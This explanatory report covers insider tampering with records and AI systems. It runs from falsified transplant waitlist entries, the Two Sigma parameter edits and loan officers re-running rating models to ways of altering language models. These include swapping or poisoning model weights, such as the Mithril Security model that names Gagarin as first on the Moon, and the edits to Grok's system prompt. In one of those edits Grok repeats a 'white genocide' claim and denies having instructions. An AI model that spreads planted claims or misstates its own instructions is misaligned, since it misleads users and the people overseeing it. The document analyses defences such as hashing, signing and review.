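A federal grand jury indicted the surgeon on 14 January 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters, each carrying up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, according to The New York Times' *Texas Surgeon Faces Federal Charges That He Falsified Patient Records*. The indictment gives no motive.

In a motion to dismiss the case, he acknowledges altering the criteria for all five patients and argues that they were too ill for surgery. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026) summarises the motion, which also argues that he kept the patients on the active list until their health improved and that this was consistent with the COVID-era guidance. His lawyer maintains that everything he did was lawful and in good faith. In 2024 he told the federal inspectors that he took a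 "shortcut" to make sure patients had safe transplants.

HRSA's findings partly support this defence. The guidance was online throughout the period covered by the charges, and other centres were blocking offers in much the same way, which they said was for their patients' benefit. But the guidance concerned problems relating to COVID-19, so it can't explain the change that inspectors traced to 2018. It also recommended one conspicuous range that other transplant staff could recognise. A maximum donor age of eight is harder to read as an instruction to pause offers, especially for colleagues who, according to the prosecutors, hadn't been told.

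A court will have to decide whether the entries were false statements. Unlike an invented blood result, a donor criterion records a decision, which a surgeon can defend as medical judgement. The question is hard partly because hospitals were using one field both to describe suitable donors and to stop offers altogether, and a person or program reading the database couldn't tell which purpose a given entry served.

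The network ended the practice in spring 2026. OPTN's *Discontinuation of COVID-Era Practice Regarding Waitlist Screening Parameters* (2026) requires hospitals to use the formal inactive status and forbids criteria intended to prevent offers. The network also plans to review the data regularly for extreme ranges. It plans to build safeguards into the system as well, according to OPTN's summary of its March board meeting (2026).

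The criminal case was still open in August 2026. Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) reported in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that the surgeon was due back in federal court on August 20. He also faces civil suits from patients' families.

### Altered laboratory values in Germany

In the German liver transplant scandal of 2012, doctors used false records to move their patients up the waiting list. That summer, the public learned that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported false medical data to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries. Investigators then found irregularities at other centres.

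Germany had ranked most liver patients since 2006 by a score called MELD, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. It estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant, and it uses three blood measurements. Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. The standard formula, with bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, is:

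MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. A patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week gets a creatinine value of 4, because dialysis cleans the blood and would otherwise make failing kidneys look healthy.

Under this last rule, a single false statement can greatly raise a patient's score. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a normal creatinine of 1 scores 4.2 + 4.5 + 0 + 6.4, or 15. If a doctor falsely reports dialysis, the creatinine term rises from 0 to 13.3 and the score becomes 28, which gives the patient the priority of a much sicker group. *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) and Allocation of Donor Livers* (Wiesner, Edwards and colleagues, 2003) reports American data in which about 6 per cent of patients scoring between 10 and 19 died within three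 months, compared with about 20 per cent of those scoring between 20 and 29.

The manipulations at Göttingen included false dialysis reports and altered laboratory values. A score of 28 is common among people who need a liver, so the software could not detect a false one from the number alone. The people harmed were harder to identify than in Houston, because each patient who moved up displaced others across the whole Eurotransplant area, and the displaced patients' own records were accurate.

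The difficulty of identifying victims affected the criminal case. Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, among other offences, arguing that patients he had pushed down the list might die. The regional court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. In 2013, parliament had made it a crime to deliberately falsify a patient's data for the waiting list, so prosecutors using that law don't need to prove what happened to anyone else. The Houston charges likewise concern the statements themselves.

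Germany also changed how hospitals check their entries. *Liver Transplantation in Germany* (Tacke, Kroy and colleagues, 2016) describes internal and external audits and an "eight-eyes principle", under which four people share responsibility for reports that one doctor might previously have made alone. The paper traces these rules to irregularities, mainly at four centres.

The value of having four reviewers depends on what they check. If all four read the same summary containing a false dialysis report, they will probably all approve it. One reviewer who asks the dialysis unit for its treatment log could do more than the other three together. The original source can also be wrong. If someone swaps a blood sample before it reaches the laboratory, laboratory staff will record another patient's result in good faith.

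Later research has measured organ donation more clearly than the effect of these checks. Germany had 1,296 deceased donors in 2010, 1,200 in 2011 and 876 in 2013, and many people blamed the scandal for the fall. In *Decline in Organ Donation in Germany* (2018), Schulte, Borzikowsky and colleagues examined hospital records for the whole country. They found that the number of possible donors rose by 13.9 per cent between 2010 and 2015 while actual donations fell, and they attributed the decline mainly to hospitals failing to recognise and report possible donors. A loss of public trust may have contributed, but donations had begun to fall before the scandal broke, and the decline doesn't show whether manipulation became rarer afterwards.

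### Loan officers who kept trying

In banks, the person who enters an applicant's details may earn more if the application succeeds. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied this incentive in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), using roughly 250,000 loan applications from retail customers of a major European bank.

The bank's model rated each application on "hard" information, meaning facts and figures such as income and existing debts, and not on the officer's personal impression of the applicant. An application failed if its rating was worse than a fixed cut-off. Banks often adopt such rules to stop officers from favouring people they like. But the officers still typed in the information, could change it and run the model again, and their pay depended on how much they lent. The study was possible because the bank's system had saved each attempt.

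Suppose an applicant reports a monthly income of €2,400 and narrowly fails to meet the bank's standard. The officer reopens the form and enters €2,700, and the application passes. The second figure might be a lie, or the applicant might have forgotten to mention a regular bonus. An income of €2,700 is plausible, so a reviewer who saw only the final form would find an ordinary application that passed.

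Berg, Puri and Rocholl tested whether such changes were deliberate by comparing applications just above and just below the cut-off. These applicants were nearly alike, so typing errors should have been about as common in both groups. Yet officers ran many more attempts when the first one had narrowly failed. When the bank changed its cut-off during the period, the extra attempts moved to the new cut-off. This is hard to explain unless officers were responding to the cut-off itself.

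Loans that had needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which suggests that the extra attempts made some borrowers look safer than they were. If officers had only been correcting mistakes, the ratings should have become more accurate, and extra attempts wouldn't have been linked to defaults.

Some of this could have happened without any officer inventing a number. An officer who looks for errors only after a rejection will find a forgotten bonus but miss a forgotten debt, so the final application makes the borrower look safer than they are even if every correction is true. The study's evidence fits a mixture of invented numbers and one-sided corrections, and either would lead the model to underestimate the borrower's risk.

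Officers paid by volume have an obvious reason to do this, but the comparison around the cut-off can't isolate the effect of pay because all the officers in the study worked under such incentives. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David, 2018) comes closer to isolating it. The paper examines a large American bank that moved some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based partly on lending volume, while others stayed on salary. The officers with the new incentives lent more, and more of their loans defaulted. The paper covers lending decisions generally rather than repeated entries into a model, but together the two studies make it likely that pay affected what officers typed.

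Unlike the saboteurs in the previous section, most of these officers probably had no grievance and nobody outside the bank paying them. Their employer had given them a financial reason to get applications through, so vetting would have done little to prevent this. A bank that pays people for approvals and also lets them supply the model's inputs should expect some of those inputs to be skewed towards approval.

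A loan officer could easily do the same with a language model that assesses applications. The officer could reword the description of an applicant's job until the assessment improved, without stating anything flatly untrue. Free text leaves more room for this than a form with ten numbers, and two versions of a paragraph are harder to compare than two incomes. A bank can at least save every attempt and its result, and review any series of attempts that ends just past the cut-off.

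### What validation can catch

Validation means checking data before a system uses it, usually by confirming that each value has the right format and falls within a permitted range. These checks are good at catching slips, such as a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, and they would catch some of the Houston entries.

The preliminary limits in HRSA's letter flag an adult patient's registration if the maximum donor age is below 20, the minimum is above 40, or the range is five years or less. Similar rules apply to body size. Applied to the national list as of 1 September 2025, the rules flagged 104 registrations at 32 centres, and 74 of those registrations were active. They would also flag the Houston patient whose maximum donor age was eight, if that patient was an adult.

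HRSA's rules would probably not flag the patient whose minimum donor weight rose to 150 pounds. That is about 68 kilograms, and the rules flag a minimum only above 90. If the maximum stayed at 200 pounds, the range was about 23 kilograms wide, well above the 10 that would trigger a flag. The new limits still excluded every donor under 150 pounds, including many whom the patient could previously have accepted. An insider who knows the thresholds can exclude such donors without triggering a flag.

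Tightening the limits would catch more of these entries, but it would also stop surgeons from recording proper medical decisions about unusual patients. Warning surgeons and asking them for a reason is a reasonable compromise, because it leaves the decision with them and gives a later reviewer a reason to check against the patient's condition.

A different kind of check compares an entry with evidence that the person entering it doesn't control. The table applies this check to the examples so far and to a new one from heart transplantation.

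| Entry | Would a limit on the value catch it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult patient limited to donors aged eight or under | Yes, if the limit takes account of the patient's age | A colleague reviewing the patient's criteria |
| Minimum donor weight raised to 150 pounds | Probably not | The previous value, with the reason for the change |
| Dialysis that never took place | No | The dialysis unit's own treatment log |
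| Income raised after a failed application | No | Earlier attempts; payslips or bank statements |
| Heart patient given a device mainly to gain priority | No, because the entry is true | A medical review of whether the patient needed the device |

The heart example comes from *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026). American rules sort heart patients into tiers of urgency that depend heavily on which medical devices they are using. A hospital can therefore change a patient's priority by changing the treatment. The record would accurately show which device the patient is using, so comparing it with an independent source would not reveal that the device is no longer a reliable sign of urgency.

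Patterns across many records can help reveal false entries that look fine individually. One patient with a narrow weight range means little, but 12 altered records among 14 suggest a practice. A bank might not notice one corrected income, but it should question a loan officer whose applications repeatedly fail once and then pass by a small margin. This method works only when an insider repeats the same act often enough to form a pattern, so it misses someone who wants to harm one patient or approve one cousin's loan.

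A language model could do some of this comparing itself. Given the whole chart, it might detect that a letter describes a patient as ready for a transplant while the donor criteria exclude nearly every donor, or that a record of dialysis has no matching treatment notes. A hospital would have to instruct the model to look for such conflicts and give it records from more than one source. If the same doctor wrote both the false entry and the note explaining it, the model would find no conflict between them.

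## Unapproved changes to a model's parameters

At Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund that trades on computer forecasts, a researcher changed numbers inside models that the firm had already approved, whereas the Houston surgeon and the loan officers changed the inputs to a calculation. The case is unusually well documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, published its findings in a January 2025 order.

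Two Sigma's models predicted how stocks and other investments would perform, and the firm used the predictions to decide what to buy and sell for clients. Like a language model, each one consisted of program code and parameters, and the firm had protected the code much better than the parameters.

### A locked file and an open database

Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* summarises the SEC's order against Two Sigma. The firm kept the code for its live models in a secure file, the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. As the parameter sets grew, researchers began storing the larger ones in a separate database, celFS, and linking them to the code in the Jar. Researchers and various other staff could read and write to celFS, so any of them could change a live model without approval.

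This made the lock on the Jar much less useful. The model's forecasts could change while the code stayed exactly the same, and an engineer who inspected the Jar for unauthorised edits would have found none.

### What a decorrelation parameter does

The researcher changed decorrelation parameters, which stop a new model from repeating what other models predict. Models often draw on similar information, so if a firm simply adds their forecasts together, it counts that information twice and buys or sells more than it intended.

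A simplified version of the calculation subtracts part of the existing forecast from the new one:

adjusted forecast = new forecast − d × existing forecast

Suppose two models forecast the returns of three stocks, in per cent, and the decorrelation parameter d is 0.8. The firm adds the existing forecast to the adjusted one and invests in proportion to the total.

| Stock | Existing model | New model before adjustment | New model after adjustment | Total with d = 0.8 | Total with d = 0 |
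|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| B | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −2.0 | −1.4 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −3.4 |

After adjustment, the new model mainly adds a small positive forecast for stock B, on which the existing model was neutral. Across these three stocks, the correlation between the existing and adjusted forecasts is exactly zero. Setting d to zero turns off the adjustment and raises the correlation to 0.99, making the new model almost a copy of the existing one. The firm's bet on stock A then grows by 73 per cent and its bet against stock C by 89 per cent, although the firm has no new information about either stock.

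The unadjusted copy also looks like a better forecaster than the adjusted model. If stock A rises by 1 per cent and stock C falls by 1 per cent, the copy was right about the direction of both. The adjusted model was wrong about C, because the adjustment discounted the fall that the existing model had already predicted. A researcher whose pay depends on how well a model seems to perform, or how heavily the firm uses it, could therefore gain from removing the adjustment.

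### From the first warning to discovery

By March 2019, Two Sigma employees knew that staff could change live parameters without approval, and they told senior management that year. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions, but nobody could get agreement on any of them.

The SEC found that a researcher began changing the decorrelation parameters of live models in November 2021. In January 2022, before anyone had noticed the changes, a senior engineer wrote about the open database, saying that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that work was under way to restrict access.

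In May 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff reversed the damage before the market opened, but the accident had exposed the weakness, and in June the firm finally allowed only certain engineers to edit the database. Everyone else had to request changes through a written ticket. The restriction did not undo earlier edits. Undoing them would have required someone to compare the live parameters with the approved versions.

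In 2023 the researcher continued changing parameters by filing tickets that asked engineers to make the edits. According to the SEC, he understood that the engineers would not substantively review or question his requests. Under the ticket system, a second person made each change but was not required to find out what the change did. An engineer who had calculated the correlation between the model's forecasts and those of other models before and after a requested edit would probably have seen it jump, as in the example above.

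Global Trading reports that Two Sigma started monitoring celFS only in August 2023, and then identified the changes. Citing the authorities, Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reports that employees had noticed unexpectedly high correlations between the researcher's models and others, which led to an investigation. The two accounts are consistent if the correlations raised suspicion and Two Sigma then found evidence in the database. Two Sigma could have found both the correlations and the changes much earlier if it had looked for them.

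### Who gained and who lost

The changes affected fourteen models. The SEC found that some clients' funds and accounts made over $400 million more in total than they otherwise would have, while others made about $165 million less. Early public figures were slightly higher. Zuckerman and Chung (2023), in *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal*, reported that Two Sigma had told clients of $620 million in unexpected gains and losses combined. According to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), about $450 million of that was gains, some of it in funds in which the firm's employees invest.

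The tampering made many clients richer, but it also exposed them to risks they had not agreed to. The funds were trading in amounts their managers had not chosen, and a larger trade increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

The gains also made the tampering, which was subversion rather than sabotage, harder to notice. They exceeded the losses by more than $200 million, so a manager who looked only at the firm's total trading results would have had no reason to worry.

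### What the SEC found and what it alleges

Two Sigma settled with the SEC in January 2025. Its two affiliated advisory businesses agreed to pay $45 million each and accepted a censure and an order to stop the violations. During the investigation, the firm repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had done worse. The SEC found that Two Sigma had lacked written policies on the vulnerability and had failed to supervise its employees, findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

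The SEC also found that Two Sigma broke the agency's whistleblower rule. Between 2019 and 2024, the firm asked departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, and they risked losing pay and benefits if they didn't. Nothing in the order shows that this silenced anyone who knew about celFS. But staff had spotted the database problem years before management fixed it, and a departing engineer with a similar complaint would have had a reason to keep quiet.

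Unlike a court judgment, a settled order is an agreement between the regulator and the firm. No judge or jury weighs the evidence, and the findings bind only the parties. The researcher was not a party, and the order does not name him.

The SEC named Jian Wu in a civil complaint on 11 September 2025. Its release, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that Wu told Two Sigma his models produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other models. According to Stempel, the firm required new models to add to its existing predictions, and it allegedly relied more on Wu's models because it believed they did.

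On the same day, criminal prosecutors announced an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Wu had also secretly tested models before their approval, using data that misrepresented how they would perform afterward. Prosecutors also say that after Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, he changed parameters again to hide it.

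The alleged reward was large. Wu said he earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021. The firm awarded him about $23 million for 2022. It later cancelled $8 million in performance grants from 2021 and 2022, but Stempel reports that it had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years.

### Wu's reply and the state of the cases

Wu gave his side in a December 2023 petition asking a New York court to make Two Sigma identify the employees who had spoken about him to investors and journalists. He planned to sue those employees for defamation. He did not deny making changes. *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss* reports his argument that no formal policy required approval and that researchers often adjusted their live models to fix technical problems, update data or improve efficiency, which he called "regular and common practice". According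 to a Bloomberg report published by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed any losses on "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions.

He also connected the weak controls to a feud between the firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, which Two Sigma reported as a material risk in March 2023. The feud may help explain why the problem remained unsolved four years after employees first raised it.

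The SEC's later findings support much of what Wu said about controls. Staff had wide access to celFS, researchers used it to change how live models behaved, and the firm lacked written policies. These findings don't settle whether Wu acted honestly, because a researcher who can edit models, and regularly does so, can still mislead an employer about the effect of a particular edit.

The alleged cover-up is therefore the most important point in dispute. If such edits were routine, Wu had little reason to disguise his own. His petition came almost two years before the indictment, so it does not address the claims about misleading test data or later concealment.

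The court disposed of Wu's petition in March 2024, and Two Sigma dismissed him that year. Prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025 and described him as a fugitive. Later that month, West Side Spirit reported that his whereabouts were unknown and that the government wanted to seize his Manhattan apartment. American courts generally cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so his absence would delay any test of the evidence. In the civil case, the SEC is seeking repayment of gains, a penalty and a ban from the investment advice business. If he never responds, a judge could decide that case by default, without testing his defence.

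### Replacing the whole file

A language model's parameters are stored in ordinary files, so an insider who can write to the server or the model registry could replace those files instead of editing individual parameters. If the new files have the right names and structure, the serving software will load them without reporting an error.

An insider could replace a model with a weaker one, an out-of-date version or a copy trained to behave differently on one subject. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the third method by altering an open language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while leaving its performance on a standard test almost unchanged. It published the model under a developer's name with one letter missing. Users who asked about other subjects would have had little reason to suspect the change.

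A reviewer could not find an unapproved change by reading the model's files, because a single parameter rarely has a meaning that a person could check. There are also too many parameters to read. Saint-Luc's model, Qwen3-235B, has about 235 billion, which take up roughly 470 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes for each.

### How a hash reveals a changed file

A hash lets a computer check whether a file is identical to an earlier version without keeping a full copy of that version. A hash function calculates a short, fixed-length value from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file to match a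 given hash.

A hospital could use this as follows:

1. After testing a model, the reviewers calculate the hash of every file in it.
2. They put the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. Each time the server starts, it calculates the hashes again from the files it is about to load.
4. If any hash differs from the manifest, or a file is missing or extra, the server refuses to start and alerts someone.

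Hashing 470 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about eight minutes, which is tolerable at start-up but far too long to repeat for every question.

The manifest has to cover everything that affects the model's output. Besides the main parameter files, a language model needs settings and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers the model can process. Engineers may also add an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes how the main model behaves. If the manifest omits the adapter, an insider can alter the model while every listed file still matches the manifest. Two Sigma had a similar gap when it restricted access to the Jar but not to celFS.

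### What a digital signature adds

A hash is useful only if the manifest is genuine. An insider who can replace both the model and the manifest can calculate new hashes for the new files, and the check will pass.

A digital signature solves this with a pair of linked keys. The approver keeps the private key secret and gives the server the public key. To sign a release, the approver uses a signing algorithm to compute a signature from the manifest and the private key. The server then checks whether the signature matches the manifest, using the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If an insider changes even one hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and the insider cannot make a new one without the private key.

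A valid signature on a matching set of files therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those files, but not necessarily that the key's owner did. If an engineer leaves the private key on a shared server, anyone who can log in there can sign a replacement model. An insider could also install their own public key on the server that checks signatures and then sign whatever they like, or switch off the check, so the institution has to control who can make either change.

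Signature checks do not stop an insider from restoring a withdrawn model. If a hospital withdraws a model because it miscalculates doses and an administrator puts it back, the old files still match their manifest and the signature is still valid. The server must also check that the version is on a list of currently approved versions.

Even a correct check covers the files only at the moment the server reads them. An administrator with full control of the machine might alter the parameters in its memory afterwards. The check also doesn't cover the records and documents that the model receives later, or the system prompt, unless the institution signs the prompt separately.

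Hospitals that use a vendor's model can check less. Duke never holds the parameters of the GPT models behind Scout, so it cannot hash them. It can ask the vendor for a signed statement of which version is running, but it would then rely on the vendor's own controls. Some modern processors support remote attestation, which produces signed evidence of the software they have loaded. This could be more reliable than the vendor's statement, provided the vendor offers it and the customer has a trusted reference value to compare it with.

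### What signing would have changed at Two Sigma

If Two Sigma had signed its approved parameters and checked them against the signature before use, the direct edits that began in November 2021 would have caused a mismatch. The firm could have detected the edits without knowing who made them or why.

An engineer who changed a model's parameters in response to a ticket in 2023 would presumably have signed them as an authorised release. The signature would have been genuine, and the record would have shown who requested the change and who made it. But the models would still have copied other models' forecasts, because nobody had examined what the change did.

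If researchers adjusted live parameters as often as Wu claimed, their legitimate changes would also have caused frequent hash mismatches. Staff cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether someone corrected a rounding error or switched off decorrelation. If they see dozens of harmless mismatches a week, they will probably start approving them without investigating. Hash checks work best when a firm groups changes into occasional releases and examines each release before signing it.

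### Signing standards for models

Software companies have signed programs for decades, but a common format for signing AI models is recent. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025 and published a specification for the signature format that June. Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer contributed to the work. In March 2025, NVIDIA began signing the models in its online catalogue.

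The format stores hashes of all the model's files in one signed manifest, separate from the files, so developers can sign a model without changing it. They can use their own keys, certificates from an organisation's existing system, or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so they don't have to guard a private key for years. An outsider who has taken over the account can sign too, but a public log records each signature, and the account's owner may notice one they did not make.

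The format is voluntary, and each institution decides who may sign and what they must examine before signing. Banerjee and Aarne want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to go further by developing voluntary security frameworks with concrete guidance for each stage of an AI system's life.

A hospital that downloads an unsigned model can still hash and sign the files on arrival. This protects against later changes by its own staff, but not against changes made before the download. If its engineers compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, the hospital needs to sign the new files, because compression changes the parameters and the original signature no longer matches. Whoever compresses the model could also make other changes, so the hospital should keep a record linking the new files to the old ones and, ideally, have a second engineer repeat the compression.

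### An authentic copy of a bad model

If someone corrupted the training data before the approver signed the model, the signature will protect the corrupted version against changes and may give users more confidence in that version.

A reviewer of ordinary software can read the code before signing it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a modification to code, whereas poisoned training examples can bias a model and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. Someone approving a change to a model must therefore rely on audits of its behaviour, which can miss problems they don't test for.

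The indictment against Wu alleges that he tested models on misleading data before Two Sigma approved them. If he did, signing the models at approval would have preserved models that the firm had already misjudged. The firm would have needed someone other than the model's author to choose the test data.

### Models that are still changing

Hashes are of least use during training, because the parameters are supposed to change. Training repeatedly measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. In its simplest form, each adjustment is:

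new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the error would change if the parameter increased slightly, and the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameter. Suppose a parameter is 0.500, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.2. The new value is 0.480. If an insider has altered one example so that the gradient becomes 0.25, the new value is 0.475. Nothing about 0.475 looks wrong, and there is no approved value to compare it with. In a large model, every training step updates billions of parameters this way.

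Laboratories save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can digitally sign them. If a run has 100,000 steps and the laboratory signs a checkpoint every 1,000, it can prove that nobody altered those 100 files after signing. The signatures do not show whether anyone tampered with the training between checkpoints.

An auditor could check for unapproved changes by starting from one signed checkpoint, repeating the next 1,000 training steps with the same code and data, and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. The hashes might differ even if nobody had interfered, because computers round off results and many processors working together may add the same numbers in a different order. This produces tiny differences that grow over later steps. The auditor would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a careful insider might keep their changes within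 that limit.

Repeating one interval chosen at random would add about 1 per cent to the run's computation and have a 1 in 100 chance of covering an interval that someone had tampered with. Repeating every interval would double the computation. Neither check would reveal a false example that was already in the training data, because the auditor would train on the same example and get the same corrupted result.

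## Altered instructions and reference documents

Hashes and signatures protect the files that hold a model's parameters, but a language model also works from text that arrives with each question, including the system prompt and text from the institution's own documents. Anyone who can edit the prompt or the documents can change the model's answers without changing its parameters. The best-documented system prompt edits are two made to the chatbot Grok in 2025. The evidence on altered documents comes mostly from experiments.

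### How instructions and documents reach the model

*The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes a common arrangement, in a chatbot that teaches people about diabetes. For each question, software assembles the model's input roughly as follows:

1. It takes the system prompt, which is the same for every user.
2. It searches the document store for passages close in meaning to the question.
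3. It joins the prompt, the passages, the earlier conversation and the new question into one long text.
4. It passes this text to the model, which generates an answer.

The model's parameters retain nothing from this text, so the software must supply the system prompt with every question. An edit to the prompt therefore takes effect at the next question, for all users and without any training. An edited document affects fewer answers, because it matters only when the search selects it.

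The search usually compares lists of numbers, called vectors, that represent the meaning of each text. iatroX, a British reference tool for clinicians, first splits guidelines into passages averaging 500 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value of a UK AI clinical reference* (2025). A common measure of how close two vectors a and b are is their cosine similarity:

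similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If a question about a drug's maximum dose has the vector (0.9, 0.4) and the guideline on that drug has (0.8, 0.5), their similarity is 0.99. A parking policy with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.50, so the software picks the guideline.

If an editor changes the maximum dose in the guideline from 40 to 80 milligrams, the passage is still about the same drug, so its vector barely changes and the software retrieves it as before. iatroX doesn't answer if the passages it finds aren't similar enough to the question. This is a sensible protection against answers with no source behind them, but a falsified guideline on the right subject would pass the check as easily as the genuine one.

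### The February edit to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see the instruction because xAI let users read the prompt.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's explanation for the change. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

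Babuschkin also said that the system was working as it should. Public access to the prompt did let outsiders find and quote the line. But by his account, one employee was able to change a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval. If the employee did mean to help, the edit was careless rather than malicious, but it still favoured the company's owner.

### The change of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which the country's government strongly denies, in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of these questions, which were about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

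Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show, and its reply raised the same subject. She told the Associated Press (carried by Newsday, 2025) that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether it had instructions to promote the claim. A chatbot's answer about its own instructions is generated text and may be wrong, so investigators need the prompt itself.

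The replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

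xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Outsiders could not verify who made the change. The Associated Press wrote that it was an employee, but xAI named nobody in the statement VentureBeat quoted, and Gizmodo called the editor's identity "a real mystery". xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved, and it published no log showing whose account made the edit, how the editor got past the review or whether anyone had asked for the change. A rogue employee, an employee following an informal request and an outsider with a stolen login would all fit the public evidence. Grok's replies echoed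 views Musk has often expressed, but that doesn't identify the editor, who could have shared those views or hoped to please him.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

The company began publishing prompts that same Thursday. Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok added old instructions to its input, and the chatbot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours. Staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, then removed and tested parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible.

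Nobody has shown that an insider intended this, but the incident is a useful test of the remedies because one of the lines that xAI blamed had never appeared in the published prompts. Anyone reviewing the GitHub files would have missed it, as the software developer Simon Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* shows. Willison noted that xAI was updating those files by hand and recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

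Later that month xAI published fixes for two other problems and said it was "actively monitoring" the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025). The xAI page on GitHub showed another update on 2 September. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update. By June 2026 xAI had released a newer model, Grok 4.20, whose model card is dated April 2026, so the published prompts were apparently out of date.

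Of the nine companies in the index, only xAI and Anthropic received credit for any openness about their system prompts. But in April 2026, Willison wrote in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts for its public chat systems. Even Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools its model can use.

xAI therefore kept the promise to publish for a while and incompletely. The other two promises are harder to judge. The July failure shows that any monitoring then in place did not stop a serious fault quickly, and the company has released nothing that would let an outsider confirm that an employee can no longer change the prompt alone.

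### What a quieter edit would look like

People noticed the February edit because they could read it, and the May edit because it affected replies that had nothing to do with South Africa. Golbeck suspected that a mistake in the May instruction made the chatbot bring up South Africa far more often than the writer intended. Both edits also involved a famous owner and a public chatbot, whose strange answers users could compare within minutes.

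An edit without that mistake would have affected only questions about South Africa, where a slanted answer might pass for the model's usual opinion. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey, describes an experiment by Pelrine and colleagues in which a biased system message, supplied with factual data, skewed ChatGPT's responses. In a hospital, the equivalent might be an instruction to mention one manufacturer's product first whenever several are suitable. Every answer could be medically acceptable, and no single clinician would see enough of them to notice the preference.

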